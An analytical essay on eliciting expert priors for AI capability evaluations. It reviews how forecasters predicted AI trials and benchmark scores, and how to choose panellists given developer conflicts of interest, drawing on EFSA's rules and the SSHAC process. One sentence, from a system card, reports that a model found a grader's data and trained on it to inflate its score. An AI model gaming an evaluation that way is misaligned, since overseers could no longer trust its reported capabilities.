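The planners had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but their assumptions were still further off than the median outsider's forecast. They had wanted a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They were wrong in the other direction about one of the three core tasks, which far more people completed without AI than they had expected, and a forecast for a whole set of tasks can hide opposite errors like these.

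### What the forecasts would have done as a prior

The panel in the running example has a median of 30%, close to the respondents' 27%. Suppose an analyst had used the panel's Beta(6, 14) prior for the success rate of novices with language models. This prior gives only a 0.4% chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people. After seeing four successes, the analyst would estimate the success rate at 10%, compared with 6% under a flat prior.

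This calculation uses the width of the hypothetical panel's interval. The real respondents gave quantiles as well as central estimates, but Parry and colleagues concentrate on the medians and don't report how many intervals contained the result. That figure would be more useful for a prior, because a median of 27% would have been a serious mistake with limits of 15% and 40%, but with limits of 3% and 70% it would have honestly reflected how little the respondent knew.

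### How the respondents changed their minds

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered a second one. By then they had learned the trial's results and seen each other's forecasts. The researchers asked again about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six respondents lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

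Small changes may have been reasonable, since the trial covered only one of many things that affect the risk. The median forecast of the 15 most accurate forecasters also fell, from 0.18% to 0.10%, which is odder because the result should have surprised them least. But only six of them lowered their forecasts, so the drop may not mean much.

Respondents also predicted what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the success rate of the group with language models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, one participant changes the success rate by 1.3 percentage points, so this range is only slightly wider than the effect of a single participant.

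The respondents agreed remarkably closely about models that didn't exist yet. They had learned how hard the tasks are for beginners, but they may also have anchored on the 5.2% they had just read, so an analyst shouldn't treat their agreement as a measure of certainty. Even if the true success rate were exactly 7%, a repeat with 77 people could easily produce anything from 3% to 12%, and uncertainty about the true rate widens that range.

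### METR's trial with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools.

Before the study, 34 economists predicted on average that AI would reduce the time per task by 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The developers expected 24%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% longer. After finishing the study, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

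The experts' mistake probably didn't come from a vague question, because Becker and colleagues gave them detailed information about the trial, the software projects and the developers' experience with AI. Most of the experts could earn up to $50 for an accurate answer, and the rest up to $100. With the $50 maximum, a forecast of 39% would have earned about $19, while a forecast of no effect would have earned about $49.

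But the researchers asked each expert for a single number, so it is impossible to tell which experts thought a slowdown was quite possible and which had ruled it out.

The developers were much better at judging tasks relative to one another. The correlation between the time they predicted for a task and the time it took was about 0.6, with or without AI. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most, and the slowdown was greatest where they expected the least help. A hierarchical model could use these predictions to estimate differences between tasks, even though the developers were wrong about the overall effect. An evaluator could ask experts to rank task families by difficulty and trust that ranking more than their estimate of the overall success rate. The evidence for this approach is only suggestive, because the study was small and the developers knew their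 own projects far better than an outside panel would know a hacking test.

### Later results on developers

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, including ten from the first trial. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

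METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made recruitment harder.

Other evidence points to larger gains but is no easier to interpret. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent believed AI had made them three times as fast. Developers in the first trial had also believed AI made them faster, though it had slowed them down. METR's staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about that result.

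The experts were predicting the effect of early-2025 tools, so the newer experiment doesn't make their forecasts correct. But when models improve this quickly, a forecast that is badly wrong about one model can be reasonable for its successor. A 38% reduction was far from the truth in the first trial, but less than a year later it is at the edge of the interval for the returning developers, and METR thinks the true gain may exceed its estimates.

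### Does the direction of the error depend on the type of study?

The experts underestimated AI on a question-and-answer test and overestimated it in the trials of people using it. One explanation is that the trials measured people as well as models. The METR essay on the Active Site trial describes the trial's result as a combination of what the model could do and how well participants could use it. For example, 40% of the novices with language models never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may also not recognise wrong answers or know what to ask next. The software developers had a different problem. The AI often lacked information they had about their projects, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

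The experts' errors in predicting the trial may have less to do with AI than this explanation implies. Hong and colleagues cite research in which forecasters, on average, overestimated the effects of treatments in social science experiments. If people generally expect too much from whatever a trial is testing, the experts might have made the same mistake if the trial had tested a new textbook.

There are also very few results to go on. The three studies collected forecasts from well over 200 people, but everyone in a study predicted the same outcome, so their errors were not independent. If a coin flip decided the direction of each study's error, the two trials would err in the same direction and the test in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. Surprising results probably also attract more attention, which would make experts look worse at predicting than they are.

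The virology test is the closest comparison for a capability prior because the model worked alone on a defined set of questions. It suggests that a panel might set its prior too low, but it is one result, and forecasts of benchmark scores provide many more. The experts' overestimates of AI in the two trials don't justify lowering a panel's answer. An evaluator who wants to know both what a model can do and what people can do with it needs a separate question and prior for each.

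The three cases give a stronger reason to worry about the width of the prior. The Active Site forecast was 27% and the result was 5.2%, an error of about 1.9 on the log-odds scale. The running example's prior has a standard deviation of 0.53 on that scale, so this error would be more than three and a half standard deviations. To include it within a 90% interval, the analyst would need a standard deviation of about 1.2. The interval would then run from roughly 5% to 71%, and the prior would carry the weight of about 4 tasks instead of 20, hardly more than the generic priors that evaluators can use without asking anyone.

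## How well have experts and forecasters predicted progress on AI benchmarks?

Experts have a reputation for underestimating AI, and benchmarks offer far more forecasts to test this against than the three studies above. In 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest to predict the best scores AI would reach by June 2022 on four benchmarks. Two of them tested language models. These were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects. The forecasters expected about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU, but models reached about 50% and 68%. Progress in language models also surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also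 underestimated benchmark progress.

But some forecasts have held up well. In an older survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing high school essays. Six years later, *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, judged their forecasts "just right" overall.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament in 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months, and the organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability that each group gave to what actually happened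 on four measures of AI progress:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each figure is the chance the group gave to AI doing at least that well, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many questions. If the four outcomes were independent, such a forecaster would have an average as low as the superforecasters' by chance about once in 1,000 times, and one as low as the experts' about once in 25. But faster progress in language models probably drove all four outcomes. In that case they are closer to one surprise than to four, and even a good forecaster should expect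 outcomes they gave a 10% chance to happen about one time in ten.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by roughly one standard deviation.

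Individuals did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecasts may have beaten the no-change algorithm but didn't beat the trend. These results aren't specific to AI, since the questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy. The institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Benchmark scores changed quickly, so assuming no change would have predicted them very poorly. A later section compares panels with trends on AI tests specifically.

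The experts' figures may also depend on only a few AI specialists. So few AI experts answered some of the tournament's other AI questions that *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* combined their forecasts with those of experts in other subjects.

### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked the public to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of that year. Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each score. The research organisation Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, later analysed the 421 responses.

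| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
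| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the last figure in that row may refer to the lower score. On the other four benchmarks combined, 80% of the intervals contained the result, which is the intended rate.

These forecasts are much better than the tournament's, and the respondents were not a typical expert panel. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of these had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

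Expecting rapid progress would have helped in a year when progress was rapid, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason for high scores. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 had answered before the announcement and 275 afterward, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI reports that the median of the early forecasts was about 30% too low and the median of the later ones about 10% too high. These errors offset each other, so the combined median almost exactly matched the result. The 24% was OpenAI's own figure,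 while the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 had scored closer to 19%.

The RE-Bench score of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, and either might have scored higher, in which case the forecast would have been too low.

The Cybench error is the most relevant to an evaluator with a set of hacking tasks. Based on a few dozen explanations from respondents, Epoch AI suggests that respondents failed to extend the existing trend and assumed companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test. Only the first of these mistakes is about capability. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents expected scores near 90% because benchmarks often saturate quickly once progress starts and companies were working hard on this one.

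The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. The median was only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but OpenAI raised that rating too. Many respondents had doubted that models could give real help to people without expertise. Respondents made a bigger mistake about revenue. They predicted a combined annualised total of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but it was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the true figure.

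### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP, the survey series behind the wording error in an earlier section, has a more conventional membership. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. In the summer of 2025, when the best FrontierMath score was 19%, the experts forecast the score at three future dates. They gave a median and two quartiles for each. The middle range below runs from the median expert's lower quartile to the median expert's upper quartile:

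| FrontierMath score at the end of | Median forecast | Middle range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 23% to 41% | 41% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% to 70% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2030 | 75% | 52% to 93% | 94% by September 2026 |

The forecast for 2025 was reasonable, if somewhat low, but the later ones were far too low. In little more than a year, models passed a score that a typical expert had given a one-in-four chance of being exceeded by the end of 2030. The 94% figure comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

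However, the benchmark changed during that time. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro, between the results of 41% and 94%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If half of those errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, no model could have scored above about 79% on the old version. The corrections may therefore explain part of the jump. The experts could hardly have allowed for this, since even the benchmark's developer knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems the previous October.

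AI models also soon exceeded LEAP's forecasts for programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd reports a score of 53% by the end of 2025. The difference may be because LiveCodeBench Pro's problems keep changing.

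A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and that the best earlier models had each solved one. With 15 problems, GPT-5.2's score means it solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The result suggests the experts' forecast was too low, but a single score from 15 problems can't show by how much.

The third comparison uses METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with a given success rate, based on how long a human expert would need. In April 2026, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed,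 METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was only 18 minutes below the experts' median forecast for the end of the year and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'.

Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, scored his own forecasts and other people's. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which models had passed a year earlier. Of the five forecasts he scored against his own intervals, three had outcomes inside the interval and two were much too low. His time horizon forecast of six hours was more accurate.

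This was an informal exercise, and Todd chose which forecasts to discuss. He doesn't find that people underestimated everything. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and he thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

Todd explains two of his mistakes. In early 2025, AI progress had recently sped up, and he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the faster trend. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as comparable to one from 10% to 12%, when it was more comparable to one from 10% to 20%. The log-odds scale would have helped, because a rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 on that scale and one from 10% to 20% adds 0.81.

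### Unsolved mathematics

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

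Researchers in an earlier survey gave a similar answer. They expected it to be 27 years before AI could solve such a problem and 22 years before it could prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. But they gave all but four of the survey's 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

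*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that wording the question differently can move the forecast date for the same milestone by 10 to 15 years. The median forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task also moved 13 years earlier between two surveys held a year apart. Neither shift is large enough to explain an error of 28 years.

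LEAP asked for probabilities instead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. These forecasts look much better than a forecast of 2054. Events with a 10% chance do happen, and an evaluator who had relied on these probabilities would at least have planned for the possibility.

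Many experts with low forecasts pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which they thought made the early dates almost impossible. Others doubted that language models could come up with new ideas, and they were wrong about that. A single probability can't show how much each reason contributed to the experts' doubt.

### Were the medians wrong, or the intervals too narrow?

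As with the Active Site forecasts, a badly placed median does less harm in a prior if the interval around it is wide.

On Cybench, the AI Digest median was 20 points too low, but 70% of the intervals still contained the result. That is unusually good for people estimating their own uncertainty. However, only about a third of respondents gave usable intervals, and those who did may have thought harder about the question. They were also all predicting the same few results, so a year of slower progress could have made the same people look overconfident, with forecasts that were too high.

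LEAP's median forecast for 2027 was too low, and its range was too narrow. On the log-odds scale, a typical expert's quartiles imply a standard deviation of about 1.0. The result of 94% is about 2.6 above the median of 55%, and the gap could still grow before the end of 2027. To include 94% in a 90% interval without moving the median, an expert would have needed a standard deviation of about 1.55. That interval would have run from 9% to 94%, which is too wide to be very informative.

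Pooling the experts' forecasts would have helped, but only to a limited extent, because nearly all the experts were wrong in the same direction. Across all of LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in the pooled distribution to individual experts' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. If the same split applied here, an equal-weight linear pool would have had a standard deviation of about 1.4, compared with 1.0 for a typical expert. The pool would have assigned a probability of roughly 3.5% to a score of 94% or more, compared with 0.5% for the typical expert.

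Todd tended to choose a number between the old trend and the new one, but when both seem plausible, a midpoint describes neither. Another improvement would be to put some probability on each trend. That would have represented the uncertainty more honestly and included the faster trend as a known possibility.

The tournament's published probabilities don't show whether the medians or the ranges were at fault, and neither does the researchers' median date of 2054.

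### Predicting a future record or testing an existing model

Most of these forecasts were about the best score any model would reach by a future date. An evaluator usually needs a prior for one existing model, which should be easier to state.

The main difference is how far ahead the forecasts look. In log-odds, the typical LEAP expert's standard deviation for FrontierMath was about 0.6 for a date around five months away, 1.0 for two and a half years and 1.9 for five and a half years. The panel in the running example has a standard deviation of 0.53, slightly below the LEAP figure for five months. That seems defensible for a model that is about to be tested, but it would be far too small for a forecast of the best model in 2030.

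Some of the difficulty remains because the model in the running example is a new release. The experts know that the previous release solved 10% of similar tasks, but they have to judge how much better the new one is. They don't have to guess how many more releases will follow or whether progress will speed up.

A record score also depends on which models are tested and how many attempts they get. On the 15 programming problems, a model with a true success rate of 14% has about a 5% chance of solving at least five. If ten such models took the test and their results were independent, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of them solved five or more. Unlike an evaluator with one model and a fixed test, a forecaster has to allow for this, and for developers choosing which benchmarks to work on and which results to publish.

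Evaluators may also have direct evidence about current models. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that existing models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, and estimated that about 20% were probably out of their reach. A forecaster predicting the 2027 record could only guess which of those problems a future model would solve.

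In other ways, a capability prior is harder to get right. Public benchmarks have a history of scores to study, but an evaluator's private hacking tasks may have been tried on only one or two models. Epoch AI suspects that the AI Digest respondents forecast real-world effects such as revenue less accurately partly because they had less good data. Most benchmarks in these surveys had scores well above zero, so the forecasts are little evidence of how well experts can distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from one of 3%.

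Cybench gives a rough idea of how large the error on hacking tasks might be. The forecast was 62% and the result was 82%, a difference of about 1.0 on the log-odds scale, or nearly two of the running example's standard deviations. If the panel's median of 0.30 were too low by the same amount, the model's true success rate would be about 0.54, just outside the panel's 90% interval. A panel that meets a few weeks before a test should usually do better than people forecasting a year ahead, but the surveys don't measure how much better.

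## Who should sit on the panel, and what role should developers have?

The forecasts in the last two sections don't show that any one group is reliably best at predicting AI results, so an evaluator has to choose panellists mainly by what they know and what they stand to gain. But the people who know most about a new model work for the company that built it, and the test result could affect the model's release date, their pay or the value of their shares.

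### What each group knows

Developers' staff have seen the model's training and internal tests, some of which the developer later describes in a system card, a public report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports several facts that an outsider could hardly have guessed beforehand. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, made a piece of code run 190 times faster with standard tools and 427 times faster with experimental ones. Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 Cybench hacking challenges it was given on all ten attempts. On a forecasting task, it found the data that the grader would use and trained on them, which would have inflated its score if nobody had checked. An employee who knows such things can judge how much a model will gain from better tools and how much of a high internal score will remain after an outside check.

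Independent evaluators have tested models from several companies. They know how scores on private tasks compare with published ones, and how often a model fails a test because a tool is broken rather than because the model is weak. Academic AI researchers are more likely to know why a training method works and where it has failed before. That knowledge is most useful when a new model uses a new method and its predecessors' scores are a poor guide.

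Specialists in the tested field know what makes a task hard and which wrong answers look right. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a plant-disease exercise in which two teams with specialists and three teams of general microbiologists worked with the model. The teams with specialists scored only slightly higher, and graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, but the specialists noticed a trade-off that the model hadn't flagged. Anthropic also warns that one biology test's automatic scoring may reject some workable answers and accept some that would fail in a laboratory. A specialist on the panel could point out such problems before anyone gives an estimate.

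Superforecasters bring experience with probabilities and a habit of looking for comparable cases. In the running example, the panel's median implies that the new release will triple the last one's score, and a superforecaster would probably ask how often past releases have done that.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants thought that useful estimates require knowledge of both AI and the relevant field, and that few people have both. Some thought superforecasters could match specialists on certain estimates, but others doubted that this would hold for new and highly technical questions.

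A panel can make up for some of this if its members explain things to each other. For the running example, a reasonable panel of six might have two independent evaluators who have run hacking tests, two cybersecurity specialists, one academic AI researcher and one superforecaster. It is harder to decide whether to add someone from the developer.

### Why a developer's interest can push either way

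Developers may give estimates that are too low. Jackson and colleagues say developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to play down the risks of their systems. A low prior also makes a short test less likely to trigger safeguards or delay a release.

But developers also sell capability, so a company that is raising money may want investors to hear that its model can do expert work. The same hacking score can be both a reason for safeguards and a selling point. For example, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, and gave priority to organisations that would use those skills to secure their software.

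A developer may also want the result to look unremarkable. Suppose its staff have seen the model solve 60% of the tasks in a similar internal test. Under the panel's prior, with a median of 0.30, a score of 12 out of 20 would be a surprise, and journalists and regulators might ask what had happened. Under a prior centred on 0.60, the same score would be expected. The employees' interest and their honest belief both favour the higher prior here, so having an interest doesn't prove that an estimate is wrong. Staff who want the model to look like a breakthrough have the opposite incentive, because a low prior makes a good score more impressive.

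Employees of the same company don't all have the same incentives. A safety researcher asking for more staff might prefer a high estimate, while a colleague whose bonus depends on the launch date might prefer a low one. An analyst who knows only where an expert works therefore can't tell whether to adjust the expert's estimate up or down.

Outsiders have interests too. Academics may depend on AI companies for funding or computing power, and evaluators depend on them for access to unreleased models. For example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and METR says it wants to limit such rights to removing sensitive information.

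### When the forecaster can influence the test

Developers can affect the evaluation result as well as the forecast. They supply the model, and may choose which version the evaluator gets, for how long, and with which tools. Before the release of Mythos Preview, an outside tester had so little time to run its AI research tasks on the model that Anthropic treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Nothing suggests that the time limit was meant to keep the score down.

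An employee who predicts a low result, such as 0.20, and then leaves a useful tool out of the test can make the forecast look accurate and the model look harmless. So anyone who works on capability elicitation or scoring for the test should stay off the panel, whoever employs them.

Some of the developer's staff may also have run the model on the evaluator's own tasks. Their estimate isn't a prior, because updating it with the official test results would count much of the same evidence twice. Results from similar but separate tasks are legitimate evidence, and the panel should hear about them.

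### How a stake changes the best answer

Organisers sometimes pay experts for accuracy in the hope of getting honest answers. Suppose an expert thinks an event has probability p and reports r. The organiser deducts b(1 − r)² from the expert's fee if the event happens and br² if it doesn't. On average, the expert loses

b[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = b(r − p)² + bp(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on r, so the expert minimises their expected penalty by reporting r = p. The same holds for a success rate if p is the expert's mean forecast and the organiser scores r by its squared difference from the share of tasks solved.

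Now suppose the expert also gains c for each unit increase in r, because a higher estimate is good for their employer. If a higher estimate is bad for the employer, c is negative. The part of the expected payment that depends on the report is

−b(r − p)² + c·r

Its slope is −2b(r − p) + c. The payment is highest where the slope is zero, which gives

r = p + c/(2b)

If this falls below 0 or above 1, the best report is 0 or 1.

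Take an expert who believes that the model in the running example will solve 30% of its tasks:

| Accuracy reward, b | Stake, c | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | none | 0.30 |
| $1,000 | −$200 | 0.20 |
| $1,000 | +$200 | 0.40 |
| $2,000 | −$200 | 0.25 |
| $10,000 | −$200 | 0.29 |
| $50 | −$200 | 0 |

In the second row, the expert gains $2 for every percentage point they take off their estimate. By reporting 0.20, they lose $10 of the accuracy reward on average but gain $20 elsewhere. In the last row, the reward is so small compared with the stake that the expert can expect to earn the most by reporting zero. Most forecasters in METR's trial of AI coding tools could earn no more than $50.

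Real stakes could be much larger than $200. Suppose an employee owns shares worth $1 million, and each 10-point rise in the panel's estimate makes a delay more likely, which lowers the shares' value by 0.1%, or $1,000. If the employee is one of ten panellists with equal weight, raising their estimate by 10 points raises the panel's by one point and costs them $100, so c is −$1,000. To limit the distortion to one percentage point, the organiser would need to set b at $50,000, and a very bad forecast could then cost the employee tens of thousands of dollars.

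Many stakes depend instead on whether the estimate crosses a threshold. Suppose an expert gains $10 if their estimate is no higher than 0.50, and b is $1,000. Reporting 0.50 instead of their true belief p costs them b(p − 0.50)², which is less than $10 for any p between 0.50 and 0.60. An expert who believes 0.58 therefore earns more by reporting 0.50, while one who believes 0.30 has no reason to lie. The stake distorts reports only when the true belief is just above the threshold, where misreporting could change the decision.

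An expert can also exaggerate their confidence without changing their median. If everyone on the panel kept the median near 0.30 but halved the width of the interval, the estimate after 12 successes in 20 attempts would be 0.36 rather than 0.45, and the probability that the true rate exceeds 0.50 would fall from 26% to less than 1%. Paying experts for the accuracy of a single number would not prevent this, so the organiser would have to score the whole distribution.

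### What larger rewards, disclosure and exclusion achieve

The formula describes a temptation, and most people wouldn't lie for $20. Pride and reputation have the same effect as a larger b. But an employee who has spent a year on a model may also come to believe whatever suits the company, which would bias p itself. Larger rewards can reduce deliberate distortion but not eliminate it, and they may not help much with a bias the expert can't see. They also give anyone who can influence the test a stronger reason to make their forecast come true.

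Experts still have a stake after they disclose it. An analyst who knew b and c could reverse the distortion by subtracting c/(2b), but experts who disclose how many shares they own may not know how much their estimate will affect the price. Disclosure does let the analyst calculate the prior with and without the interested experts and publish both versions. In an equally weighted panel of six with a total prior weight of 20 tasks, one employee who lowers their estimate by 10 points lowers the panel's mean by 1.7 points and the posterior mean after a 20-task test by about 0.8 points. If three of the six do this, the posterior mean falls by about 2.5 points.

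Excluding experts who have a stake in the results removes their direct influence, but the panel also loses their knowledge. Other fields have found ways to draw on such experts' knowledge without giving them a vote.

### The European Food Safety Authority's rules

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses pesticides and other products for the European Union. Its independence policy accepts that not every interest is a conflict, since, as EFSA puts it, people's interests and experience are what make them experts. The detailed rules, which EFSA (2025) has applied since March 2025, are nonetheless strict. A similar set of rules would remove many candidates from an AI panel:

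| EFSA's rule for panel members | Whom it could exclude from an AI panel |
|---|---|
| No current industry employees or investors | Developers' staff and shareholders |
| A two-year wait after employment or consultancy on the same subject | Recent leavers, and evaluators whom a developer has paid |
| No more than 25% private money in the expert's research funding on the subject | Academics who rely on AI companies |
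| No reviewing one's own work | The people who designed the test |

The investment rule exempts funds that the expert has no control over. People who left industry jobs between two and five years ago can sit on the panel but can't chair it.

EFSA still gets evidence from people it would not appoint by inviting them as *hearing experts*, who may present information and answer questions but may not draft, vote or join the discussion of EFSA's conclusions. They have to declare their interests, which EFSA publishes but doesn't screen because hearing experts have no part in the decision. Working groups can ask for a waiver for a conflicted expert only if the person's knowledge is essential, nobody suitable can replace them, and a hearing wouldn't be enough. EFSA never grants a waiver to a current industry employee.

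EFSA also checks a random sample of declarations twice a year, and can ask for tax records. An expert who hides a conflict of interest can face a ban of up to ten years, and if EFSA suspends or dismisses someone, it reviews the work they contributed to.

Strict rules don't end arguments about who is independent. NutraIngredients' *EFSA defends independence as new data shows 46% of experts have conflicts* (2017) reports on a count of experts with conflicts of interest by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. EFSA objected that the group seemed to treat jobs at respected scientific institutes, and even attendance at an industry-sponsored event, as reasons for exclusion. The dispute is older than the current rules, but an AI panel could easily face a similar one, such as whether free access to a model counts as funding.

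By the time a former employee of an AI company could join a panel after the two-year wait, much of what they knew about the company's models would be out of date. Food safety panels can wait two years for a toxicologist and still get most of the benefit, but an AI panel under the same rule would have to get nearly all its inside knowledge from hearings.

### Separate roles in the SSHAC process

Two major studies in the 1980s estimated earthquake risks at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed significantly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two partners later asked a committee how such studies should use experts. The resulting process is called SSHAC, after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. The current guidance, NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, dates from 2018. It divides the work into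 roles that would suit an AI panel well:

| SSHAC role | Task | Who could do it on an AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Resource expert | Presents data impartially, including their limits | The developer's engineers |
| Proponent expert | Argues for a particular view and defends it | A developer's scientist, and an outside critic |
| Evaluator | Questions both, weighs the evidence and produces the distribution | Panellists with no stake in the model |
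| Sponsor | Pays, and may watch the workshops without intervening | The government body or company that commissions the test |
| Peer reviewer | Checks that the panel considered all the evidence and justified its judgements | Outside experts who give no estimates |

The separation lets someone argue a case openly without also judging it. In the running example, two engineers might first present the previous release's results, the new model's scores on similar tasks, and the tools it will have. A scientist from the company might then argue for a success rate of 0.20 because the model loses track of long tasks, while an outside researcher argues for 0.50. The visitors leave after the panel has questioned them all. The six panellists then write down their judgements privately and start the SHELF discussion.

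SSHAC also lets evaluators argue for their own theories for part of a workshop, as long as everyone knows they have changed roles and they return to being impartial afterwards. According to NRC, this has worked well in practice, with people admitting weaknesses in their own models and sometimes recommending against using them.

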